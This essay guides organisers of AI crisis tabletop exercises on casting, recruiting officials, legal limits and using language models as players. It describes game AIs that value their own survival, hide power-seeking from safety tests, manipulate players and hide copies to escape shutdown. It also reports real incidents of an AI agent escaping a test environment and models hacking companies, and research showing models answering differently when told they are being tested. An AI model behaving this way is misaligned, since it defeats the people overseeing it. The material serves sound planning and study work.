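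Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described playing the AI in an exercise with a dozen people around a conference table. The players of the US president and his chief of staff sat opposite him, and one man on his left played the whole "AI safety ecosystem". Adler began by rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but, if it had to choose, would put its own survival ahead of what was right for people. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and in each the AI became more capable, including at training still more powerful AI systems.

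The dice reflect the view of the exercise's designers, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. They also stop players from deciding the question by their own opinions, since a safety researcher might otherwise make every AI treacherous and an engineer might make every AI helpful. Another player's account of the exercise describes a wider range of results, in which the AI's goals may match human intentions, conflict with them, or do some of both.

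The designer still has to choose the odds that the AI is hostile. If one designer gives the AI hostile goals on a die roll of one to four and another does so only on a one, then over 12 runs the first can expect eight hostile AIs and the second can expect two. The share of runs that end in an AI takeover will differ accordingly, even if the players behave identically. Organisers who report that "the AI took over in most runs" need to give the odds next to the result. It also helps to roll in private, since players who know the AI is hostile will try to switch it off.

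Adler's other difficulty was that he expected a real superintelligence to think of better plans than his. A human player can therefore make the AI look weaker than it would be, but the other players may also credit it with abilities that nobody has demonstrated. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game with well-known AI thinkers and former officials, in which the AI openly turned against people and governments shut down every server. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by hacking or by some method they would never think of.

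The humans in that game lost because the players judged that they would. That judgement may be sound, since we should expect something much cleverer than its opponents to surprise them. But it rested on beliefs the players already held, and a sceptic who thought a few hidden computers could do little would have scored the same position as a human victory. The organiser should ask the AI player for specific moves and have someone else set the odds that each one works. If the players accept that the AI "would find a way", the note-taker should record that as an assumption.

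A human player can still make the AI bargain and lie, which dice can't. Intelligence Rising has no AI role, only a roll for whether a deployed system is safe. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly looked for blatantly harmful acts that this AI would never have committed. The AI also exploited conflicts between the other players, and during a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who controlled the computers and could write the AI's instructions. These are good ideas for people who design safety tests, but they aren't evidence of how any real model behaves. The player who described the run doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

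A reader of that account objected that the game seemed to have only a few AIs, whereas there would be thousands or millions with different goals, since copies of one model can receive different instructions. The reply was that the five largest groups of AIs in the game held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a few roles could roughly represent them all. This is reasonable if computing power is as concentrated as the designers assumed. An organiser who expects AI to be widely spread should have two or more players with different goals play the AIs.

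A safety researcher is an obvious choice to play the AI, because they know how a model might hide its intentions from its developers. But they may also have spent years thinking about how AI could defeat humanity and arrive with a plan, which would make them predictable. Pairing them with a negotiator or former intelligence officer, who knows how to play people off against each other, should make the AI less predictable. The facilitator shouldn't play the AI, because they would be ruling on their own moves.

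### How much a role brief can decide

The player who described that run had taken part in two runs of the project's exercise. In the first, the American government was far more worried about an AI catastrophe, and far more capable, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and capable one. It considered both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

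Two runs can't show that the American government's attitude determines whether humanity survives. The AI's goals come from a random draw, so a friendlier draw in the first run could have contributed to the result. The people may also have differed. At least one other person involved thought the China player could have been bolder by pressing for a deal early. The exercise also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up.

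The player's explanation is more useful than the score, because people who never saw the game can examine it and dispute its premises, such as the size of the American lead. In the first run, the United States could expect to win the race without a deal, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they feared opposing Washington. In the second run, the United States was ahead in computing power and didn't care about the risk of a takeover, so China had nothing to offer it.

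The anecdote also suggests that one sentence in a role brief, such as "Your government takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and is good at its job", may affect the ending more than anything the players decide. To measure that sentence's effect, an organiser would need to change nothing else between runs, keeping the casts similar and the AI's goals the same.

### Assigning the roles

The organiser can work through the roles in this order.

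1. Mark the roles whose real procedures matter to the claim. Look for people who hold or have held those jobs. In a rehearsal, have them play themselves.
2. Ask each of these people privately what they couldn't say in front of the others. If the exercise depends on it, move them to the same job in a fictional organisation or to the job one level up.
3. Look for bosses with their subordinates and regulators with the companies they regulate. Seat them at different tables, or collect written moves before anyone speaks.
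4. Give the most senior jobs to people who have briefed the holders of those jobs.
5. Give foreign and rival roles to people who have studied those governments or companies, or negotiated with them. Spend most of the briefing time here.
6. Choose who will play the AI. Set the odds for its goals, and name someone else to rule on what it can do.
7. Hand out the common facts, collect private judgements, and only then reveal the roles.

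Suppose the organiser wants to explore what happens after the theft of Corvane's model, and seven people have accepted.

| Player | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security manager at a real AI lab | Corvane's head of security | He knows how a lab investigates a theft, and can discuss an invented company's mistakes |
| Founder of a software company | Corvane's chief executive | She has dealt with investors and rivals, but needs a long briefing on AI labs |
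| Serving deputy secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce | She knows the legal powers, and the higher post frees her from some of her department's positions |
| Former White House national security aide | US president | He has watched a president decide |
| Scholar of Chinese politics | Chinese president | She can explain her moves with evidence that others can check |
| AI safety researcher and retired trade negotiator | The AI, jointly | He knows which tests an AI might evade, and she knows how to exploit a quarrel |

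The Chinese president is the role played least reliably, because a scholar knows what Chinese leaders have done in public but much less about how they argue in private. If the organiser can run the exercise twice, she should give the role to another scholar of China the second time, with the same brief, the same dice results and, as far as possible, similar players in the other roles. If the first scholar retaliates against an American blockade and the second offers talks, she should not present either response as what Beijing would do.

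## Getting officials and executives to take part

The exercise on the theft of Corvane's model calls for a serving deputy secretary of commerce and a security manager from a real AI lab, and both would be hard to recruit. The deputy secretary has a full diary, and a real crisis could call her away an hour before the start. She may also worry that a reporter will find out she took part. The security manager needs permission from an employer that gains little by letting him talk. Organisers have responded by shortening exercises, promising confidentiality and accepting substitutes, but each of these limits what an exercise can show.

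### Two hours without preparation

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are short enough for a busy person to attend one between other meetings. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how, in the 1990s, senior members of the national security community and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries used the same method to work through attacks on information systems during a regional conflict.

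The AI version lasts two hours and has two turns and 10 to 16 players. Players need no preparation because, as Smith and colleagues describe, the staff have done it for them. An expert briefs the players at the start of each turn and answers questions. The facilitator, acting as national security adviser, then leads a discussion of options that the players' fictional staffs have already drafted. The scenario is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that anything it doesn't mention is as it is today. They represent the interests of an office without having to imitate the person who holds it. The session also resembles a committee meeting, which probably helps attract people who wouldn't give up an afternoon to play a game.

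Drafting options in advance saves time, but it makes the format less suitable for finding new ideas, because players tend to discuss the options they are given.

RAND's team scheduled a run only when it was confident of at least ten players with varied professional backgrounds. Ten acceptances are not enough, because senior people cancel. If each person who accepts has an 80% chance of turning up, the chance that all ten will come is 11%. With 14 acceptances, the chance of at least ten players is 87%, and with 16 it is 97%. Sixteen is also RAND's maximum, so everyone would still have a seat if nobody cancelled. The calculation assumes that people cancel independently, but an emergency calls away everyone from the same department at once, so a few of the 16 should be people whose work it wouldn't interrupt.

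Girven reported in October 2025 that RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run and 700 seats in total. Probably fewer than 700 people took part, since RAND's own analysts could play more than once.

If the two briefings and the closing review take half an hour of a two-hour exercise, thirteen players share the remaining 90 minutes, or about seven minutes each. Each player has three or four minutes per turn to understand the crisis, state a view and answer someone else's. That is enough time to show what people ask first, which facts they need and where their first instincts clash, but not enough for hard bargaining or for players to reconsider a decision overnight.

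The players also never find out whether their decisions would have worked. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so in its Robot Insurgency scenario the AI agents keep spreading no matter what the committee ordered a week earlier. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first response in light of the new facts. This is useful, but the new facts didn't result from that response.

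Players' lack of preparation may produce some of the findings. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They had no detailed list, so they fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical. A real committee could call its staff, who might have a better list.

Some officials do give more time. CISA's *Secure Tomorrow Series Scenario Workshop Facilitator Guide* (2023) plans for seven hours, in one day or over two consecutive afternoons online. The Canadian workshop that CIGI ran with the Privy Council Office took a full day, and its roughly 30 participants, who included security and intelligence officials, received a background paper in advance. The host probably made this possible, because a Canadian official can more easily justify a day away from her desk when the prime minister's department is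 a co-host than when a think tank alone invites her. An organiser without such a host can expect to get two hours.

The short format has allowed RAND to repeat its exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 runs about economic disruption, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total for all scenarios in the hundreds.

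### Whom RAND invited and who came

For the Robot Insurgency scenario, RAND's team began with current and former officials whose latest office dealt significantly with AI policy. It then extended the search to agencies with major national security responsibilities that AGI might affect. Next it invited people recommended by earlier invitees, and policymakers who had worked on AI even if their latest post didn't involve it. Finally, it added people suggested by RAND's own AI policy experts.

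The team started by choosing offices and ended up choosing people. An office that handles export controls belongs on the list whether or not its head thinks AI matters, but a person recommended by an earlier guest is likely to share that guest's interest in AI, and perhaps the guest's opinions. RAND wanted both technical and non-technical policymakers, but it still looked for people interested in AI, so an official who thinks the subject is overblown was less likely to be invited. An organiser can partly avoid this by asking each agency, instead of each guest, to suggest the next person.

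Four groups played the scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues counted the players as follows; the totals are additions.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
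| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only seven of the 50 players (14%) were current or former principals, while 33 (66%) were analysts. Eleven of the 17 people with government experience played in run 4. The other three runs had two, three and one, so none of those runs could have reached the minimum of ten without analysts.

The report's text gives a different impression from its table. Smith and colleagues write that two of the four groups included current or former senior principals in roles they knew directly, and that two contained a mix of former principals, RAND analysts and people from other research organisations. If these are four separate groups, every run had a principal, but the table lists none in run 3. The two descriptions may overlap, since run 2 could fit both. In that case neither covers run 3, which had one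 member of government staff and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The table is safer to rely on because it counts each run separately, but it combines current and former officials, so it doesn't show how many players were in office at the time.

This affects how much readers can infer from the agreement between runs. All four groups wanted a faster way to identify who had launched the attack, but only one group was made up of officials, and the other three were mostly analysts. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the drafted options as it gained experience, so any difference between the officials' run and the others might come from those changes. These are not problems for system exploration, but they would be for anyone who cited the four runs as evidence of what principals would do.

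The Viral Uplift scenario, about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident, had 119 players in ten runs, or about 12 per run. Shenk and colleagues describe them as senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. This description does not give the size of each group, and the officials come first in the list but may not have been the largest. If the proportions matched those in the Robot Insurgency runs, about 17 of the 119 were principals and 24 were government staff, but the proportions may have been different. The mix also matters for the main result, which is that players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. That ranking would be less persuasive if half of them worked on biological surveillance.

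### Former officials, deputies and staff

Most casts include proxies, players who stand in for a kind of person the organiser couldn't get. The players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, who acted as principals in seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. One finding was that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. That is plausible, and a former federal official may well have seen the problem from Washington. But the groups RAND names don't include state or local officials, who would know it first-hand. A few calls to state emergency managers would test the finding better than an eighth run.

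Former officials are usually the best available substitute for a principal. They have more time, don't need an agency's permission, and have no current policy to defend. The former officials in the Robot Insurgency runs included deputy secretaries from several administrations, and most had at least five years' experience with senior decisions or with carrying them out. Recruiting from several administrations also makes it less likely that one White House's habits will be mistaken for the way government works.

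Former officials' knowledge gets out of date. Someone who left office in January 2021 never handled a policy question about ChatGPT, and agencies' powers may have changed since. She may now advise a company with a stake in the questions the exercise covers. She also can't go back to her department and fix the problems a rehearsal exposes, so casting her in one wastes much of its value.

For a rehearsal, a serving deputy can be a better choice than the principal. Deputies know the current arrangements, often stand in for their bosses, and have the authority to change a procedure. The National Security Council has a Deputies Committee that works through problems before they reach the principals, and an organiser who can get deputies but not principals could set the exercise there. The players would then be doing their own jobs, and the organiser could report modest findings about deputies instead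 of doubtful ones about cabinet members.

Staff are easier to recruit than the leaders they work for and may know more about the details. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) cites research suggesting that people who have spent a long time in leadership rarely regain their former skill as specialists. Downes-Martin is concerned with senior officers who used to be wargame experts, but the same presumably applies to a cabinet secretary who was once a good cyber analyst. An organiser who needs to know whether the government can isolate an infected data centre should prefer the staff member who would write the memo on it.

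The same article suggests why staff can be poor substitutes for their bosses. Downes-Martin cites evidence that senior people tend to overestimate their control over events, because past success convinces them they can handle situations that depend largely on chance. If so, a cautious analyst playing a principal will get the behaviour wrong. The analyst might ask for another day of evidence when a principal who had managed four crises would order the shutdown and expect it to work. A role brief can tell the analyst to be confident, but it can't provide the experience behind a principal's confidence. There may therefore be no good substitute for experienced leaders when an exercise is used to support claims about how leaders behave under pressure.

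### When senior people change the exercise

Recruiting senior people can also damage the exercise. Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, writes that the game director's boss, the senior players and the sponsor who commissions the game often try to change the design, sometimes during play, although they are seldom experts in designing games. He calls them the "three witches", after *Macbeth*. They may already have an answer in mind, so their changes can cast doubt on the results even when they mean well.

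He gives several examples from his own experience. In one major wargame, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative changed the design partway through, over the director's objections. The director could no longer compare events before and after the change, and lost information the sponsor needed. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game as he played, which seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had asked for them.

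In an AI exercise, a former national security adviser might announce in turn one that China would never steal a model this way, and ask the facilitator to drop the theft. She may be right, but if the facilitator agrees, this run can no longer be compared with the three before it, and the players can't discuss the problem they came for. The facilitator can note what she said, ask her to play on, and return to the objection in the debrief.

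Downes-Martin's main remedy is objectives analysis, in which the director interviews the sponsor about the game's purpose so that everyone involved works towards the same aim. He also suggests recruiting senior players early instead of merely inviting them. Once the sponsor's purpose is clear, the director meets each candidate, explains the design and asks for an explicit commitment to play the game as designed. Candidates can suggest improvements while there is still time to use them, and the director should replace anyone who won't commit. If a player still insists on a change during play, the director explains the likely harm, stops the game if necessary and refers the matter to the sponsor. The game report should record who asked for any change and what effect it had.

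That advice is hard to combine with a promise of no preparation. A half-hour meeting would add a quarter to the time each senior player spends on a two-hour exercise. A ten-minute call is probably enough to explain the purpose and get their commitment.

His evidence comes from cases he saw in naval games, and he doesn't say how often such interference happens. A retired general also has no authority over a think tank's facilitator, but can still be hard to overrule, especially if the organiser hopes he will bring two serving colleagues next time.

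Sponsors cause trouble when they delegate to their staff. When one sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin their boss's top priority, he refused to proceed until he had met the boss, who contradicted them. For the objectives analysis, he recommends asking in person, with the staff present, what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't already have it and when they are leaving the post. He adds that if the sponsor leaves all discussion of the game to a subordinate, the organisation will lose interest when that subordinate moves on.

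The question about leaving matters even more with political appointees, because a change of government can remove all of them at once. RAND published its Robot Insurgency report on 22 October 2025, between four and seven months after the first run. An official who expects to leave in January 2029 and wants three months to act on the results needs the report by October 2028. If the report takes seven months, the first run has to take place by March 2028. Inviting career civil servants along with appointees makes the lessons more likely to survive the transition.

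RAND started the series itself, without a government sponsor, and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts. It states that donors have no influence over its findings. Because no department was a sponsor, none could steer the design towards an answer it wanted, but RAND also had no promise from them to use the results.

### Press, secrecy and careers

Senior people take part more freely when they can be wrong in private. In July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played US officials in a war game about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The scenario began with a large Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, followed by suspected Chinese attacks on American ports, railways and airports. According to coverage by the news site Nextgov, quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, reporters received a summary of the scenario and heard opening remarks, then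 had to leave so that lawmakers and staff could speak candidly. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) therefore describes the problem lawmakers faced, but outsiders have little evidence of how they handled it.

That compromise gives politicians some publicity and protects them from the worst of it. A member of Congress who says during the exercise that she would let a port go dark to save a power station has made a reasonable choice between two bad options, but a headline could make it look as if she had simply abandoned the port. Both parties took part, which probably also helped, since neither could easily mock the other for attending.

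The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. CIGI also invited participants to comment on a draft of the report. Reviewing a draft reassures officials who worry about how their words will look, but it also gives them a chance to soften a finding. An organiser can limit this risk by asking for factual corrections and publishing any disagreement alongside the original text.

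Senior guests like to know who else will be there, so keeping the guest list secret before the exercise can put them off. CISA's guide suggests sending participants one another's biographies beforehand if the sponsor allows it. An organiser who has promised anonymity can send a list of job titles without names, such as "former deputy secretary, national security" and "security manager, AI company".

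Classified information is easier to deal with than reputation. RAND gave its players a fictional intelligence assessment so that officials could react to it without discussing real intelligence. The facilitator should still tell them not to use what they know to correct the fictional assessment, since a remark like "they can't do that yet" could give away a secret.

### What the law restricts

American law seldom stops an official from playing, but it affects who can pay, who can ask for advice and what rival companies can discuss. Smith and colleagues don't mention anyone declining an invitation, for legal or other reasons, so these limits may matter less in practice than they appear to.

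Federal ethics rules generally let executive branch employees accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from the same source, which covers a sandwich but not a hotel room. For an event in another city, the organiser usually has to offer the travel costs to the agency, which can accept them under a separate law if it approves beforehand. A two-hour session near the participants' office avoids most of these complications. Members of Congress follow the rules of their own chambers.

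Former officials face restrictions on lobbying. For a year after leaving office, a senior official generally can't contact her old department on someone else's behalf to seek official action. The ban is permanent for specific matters she handled personally and substantially, such as a contract. Arguing in role as treasury secretary isn't lobbying, but pressing her successor during a coffee break about a decision that affects her new employer might be.

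The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice, if they include anyone from outside the federal government. Such a group needs a charter and a balanced membership, and its meetings are normally open to the public, which would defeat the purpose of a confidential exercise. The Act usually does not cover an exercise that a think tank runs on its own initiative. It is more likely to apply if a department commissions the session, seats company staff beside its officials and asks everyone to agree on real recommendations. The regulations exclude meetings where officials seek advice from each person individually, so the facilitator can collect separate written views and limit group decisions to the fictional scenario.

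Competition law matters when rival companies attend the same exercise. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of plans about prices, output or launch dates can be evidence of one. Two executives who agree, as the heads of invented companies, to delay their models for six months have made no real agreement, but if they then tell each other when their own next models are due, their lawyers have reason to worry. Delays are likely to come up, since Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have all said AI development should slow down. Fictional companies, a written agenda and a competition lawyer in the room all reduce the legal risk.

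Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law also bind lab staff, whatever the facilitator promises about attribution. Securities law further restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has issued a prospectus for such a sale, so its executives may currently be harder to recruit than their public statements about AI risk would suggest. Before sending an invitation, the organiser should ask the agency's ethics office or the company's lawyers what would make it easy to accept.

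### Reaching AI companies

Organisers have mostly reached lab staff through an institution the company already deals with or through personal contacts. Company security specialists came to CISA's 2024 exercises because they would need to call the agency in a real attack. Four AI companies brought in Intelligence Rising for their own staff to play. The AI Futures Project has had lab researchers among its players, and some of its staff used to work in the labs. Its *AI 2040*, a scenario about delaying superintelligence, draws on conversations with experts at major American AI companies, direct experience at OpenAI, and tabletop exercises. Players recruited through personal contacts are well informed but may already share the organiser's worries.

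Executives also run exercises among themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a republished Axios story, reports that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds preparedness exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

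According to the story, the company planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI but face serious obstacles. A congressional staffer who had drafted one of the relevant bills could quickly tell them whether that was realistic. The House members in the July war game had the reverse problem of guessing how companies would act. They had to decide how closely to work with the private operators of ports and railways, but the accounts mention only members and staff as players. RAND's player table for Robot Insurgency has no row for company staff either, although players in every run said that they would need companies' help.

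Axios reports that executives want to shape the laws that would follow a first disaster. That may persuade them to join an exercise with officials, but it also gives them a reason to use it for lobbying. An organiser can ask them to supply facts about how their companies work, and have someone else in the cast propose the legislation.

### Since the incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. That same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. No published count shows whether more officials have taken part in AI exercises since then, though the incidents might have made them take the exercises more seriously.

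The committees almost certainly arranged the House war game before the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure, so it isn't evidence of a response to either. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted it on Tuesday, 21 July, only about a week after the attack and before the disclosure. RAND's reports don't show a response either, because the Societal Warfare runs ended in April 2026 and the 26 runs in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* ended in February.

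LBC's *AI bosses to visit White House after rogue models launched cyber attacks* reports that the White House responded by inviting Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting on voluntary government testing of advanced models. The meeting may have been a better use of time with company leaders than a role-play, because the government needed real commitments from them.

Finance ministries have shown the clearest new interest. On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 group of large advanced economies intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, as financial services become more digital and interconnected. *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the next day that officials had not announced a date.

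## Language models as players

When nobody suitable accepts an invitation, the organiser can give the seat to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A model has no scheduling conflicts, needs no permission from an ethics office, and can play the same role fifty times. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had one play HAIWIRE, a published tabletop exercise about AI incidents that can take a small group of people 20 minutes or more. The model finished in under a minute on a consumer graphics card.

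At that speed, an organiser could complete the 20 runs that a comparison between casts might need before a human group had finished one. But even 50 runs only show more precisely how that model plays, not whether a deputy secretary would do the same.

### Turning a role brief into a prompt

Hogan and Brennen built their system, Snow Globe, at IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In Snow Globe the role brief becomes a persona, a written description of the player's outlook. Each turn, the software sends the model a prompt containing the persona, a record of events so far, and the question of what the player does in response. The model's answer is the player's move. Another model, called the control, reads all the moves and writes an account of what happens next. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" to the control's instructions was enough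 to produce events that no player had ordered.

In the Corvane exercise, the Chinese president's persona might describe him as wanting a copy of the company's latest model and fearing exposure. Once the theft succeeds, the Snow Globe software adds it to his record but not to the American president's, because it can keep a separate history for each player. People can play any role, including control, through a web page that shows them the prompt a model would have received.

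A person should usually play the control. Hogan and Brennen report that their language-model control sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that the players hadn't made. Using one model for every role also recreates, in a worse form, the problem of a cast with a shared worldview. If the model treats a stolen AI system as easy to use, the thief will count on that, the victim will fear it, and the control will confirm it.

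To see whether personas mattered, Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute over a province between two invented countries, running it 20 times for each pair of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both personas put avoiding war above everything, four times when one leader was a hawk, and 14 times when both were. The gap between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly higher. The hawks' personas put their national goals first even if that meant war, so the test mainly shows that the model followed its instructions, which other researchers' models did not always do.

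### Snow Globe with people at the table

IQT and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation have since designed games in which people play with or against simulated characters. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal, mentions a series of these games but describes only the first in detail. In that game, held in April 2025, six people at IQT worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis among countries with fictional names. Each had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a persona chosen from a list of six: pacifist, aggressor, tactician, strategist, detail-oriented and big-picture. The people made the decisions in this game, with the models as advisers.

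An earlier play-test had gone less well. The team had surveyed the players and built each one a personalised assistant, but the assistants all behaved much alike. They ran on Mistral 7B, a model small enough to fit on a laptop, and players who expected it to look up current events were frustrated when it couldn't. In testing, it also tended to recommend negotiation even when its persona called for something else. For the April game, the team switched to the larger model, wrote a user guide with sample prompts, and offered ready-made personas. The team also noticed that long answers put players off, even when the content was good.

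In the survey after the April game, players rated the experience an average of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters reported that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of the six players would not be a whole number, so probably only four answered, and the figure means three people. The chat logs are more useful, and show that only one player, who had much more experience with prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but most of them had not checked.

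### National security experts and the models of 2024

The best-known comparison between expert players and models is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers recruited 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advise the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the players advised. The teams could choose from 21 actions across the two moves.

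In each simulated game, a single model received descriptions of six players, wrote their whole discussion, and then gave the team's decision. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The oldest model was closest to the experts by this measure, though failing to find a difference with 48 human teams doesn't prove there was none.

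The models and the experts disagreed on actions that matter in a crisis. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Of the human teams that began with de-escalation, 65% turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 86% of GPT-4o's teams. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, so the choice of length partly determined the result. The simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when they were told they had to discuss the matter. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony".

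The most damaging result for casting was that changing the players' ages, genders and professions made no significant difference to any model's choices. Describing everyone on the team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference either. An organiser who asked one of these models to simulate a team of retired generals would have got much the same game by asking for a team of diplomats.

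### What has changed with newer models

Descriptions of players now make a large difference to how models play, at least in simple games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play the heads of companies in an AI race. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps and earns more immediately. The race can end in any round from the fifth on. The leader wins a prize but may lose everything, and this risk is greater the more often it chose unsafe development. In races of three to five companies, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 6% of its decisions as leader when given a cautious persona and in 63% when given a bold one.

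Better models may not be the whole explanation, since Hogan and Brennen had already found in 2024 that personas mattered. They gave each leader a separate prompt, as Pham and colleagues did for each company. In the national security game, by contrast, the models wrote for all six players at once. An organiser should therefore give every simulated player its own prompt.

Pham and colleagues also compared two-company races between models to 340 records of people playing the same game. None of the players in the table had a persona.

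| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and models differed more in the spread of their choices than in their averages. People ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most models kept to a narrow band. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found 11 patterns, and people showed all of them. Every race Claude Opus 5 played fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with both companies choosing safety. Part of this uniformity comes from the design, because each model played against a copy of itself. Even so, the results suggest that an organiser who cast Claude Opus 5 as both chief executives would not see a race that was reckless from the start, while one who cast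 a Gemini model might see few races of any other kind.

Models can also know the rules of a game and still lose track of where the game stands. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models probably do better. A model's grasp of the game is easy to check by asking it, before it moves, who is ahead and what each side knows.

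The most direct recent comparison of language models with human players in crisis exercises used students. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same background reading and lists of actions that student groups had used in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, and the models' second-round choices matched no more often than that.

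Solopova and colleagues take the fall in agreement from round one to round two as a sign that models and people diverge as a crisis develops. Two features of their method could explain it more simply. First, the wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised the round-one figure and was not counted in round two. Second, the students heard and discussed the results of round one before choosing again, whereas the model, according to the published prompt, had to answer for both rounds in a single reply. We also don't know how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

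They also found that the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. This is plausible, but the most common category of justification included deterrence and the balance of power as well as de-escalation, so some arguments for deterrence or a balance of power may have been counted as peaceful.

Small changes of wording can matter as much as the scenario. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be, as national leaders, to start a war. The average was 21. When Chupilkin added a sentence at the start of the prompt telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and every model's score fell. The probability of winning had been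 the most important factor for 17 of the models, but civilian casualties became the most important for 12 after the change. Chupilkin didn't test the words "this is an exercise", but an organiser who puts them in a prompt should also try the prompt without them.

Language models are still weak at simulating discussion. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) studied 187 groups of four people working on a shared task. It also tried having models write the discussions, but these went in directions not seen in the human ones, and the comparison used only the human transcripts.

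### Standing in, sparring and rehearsing

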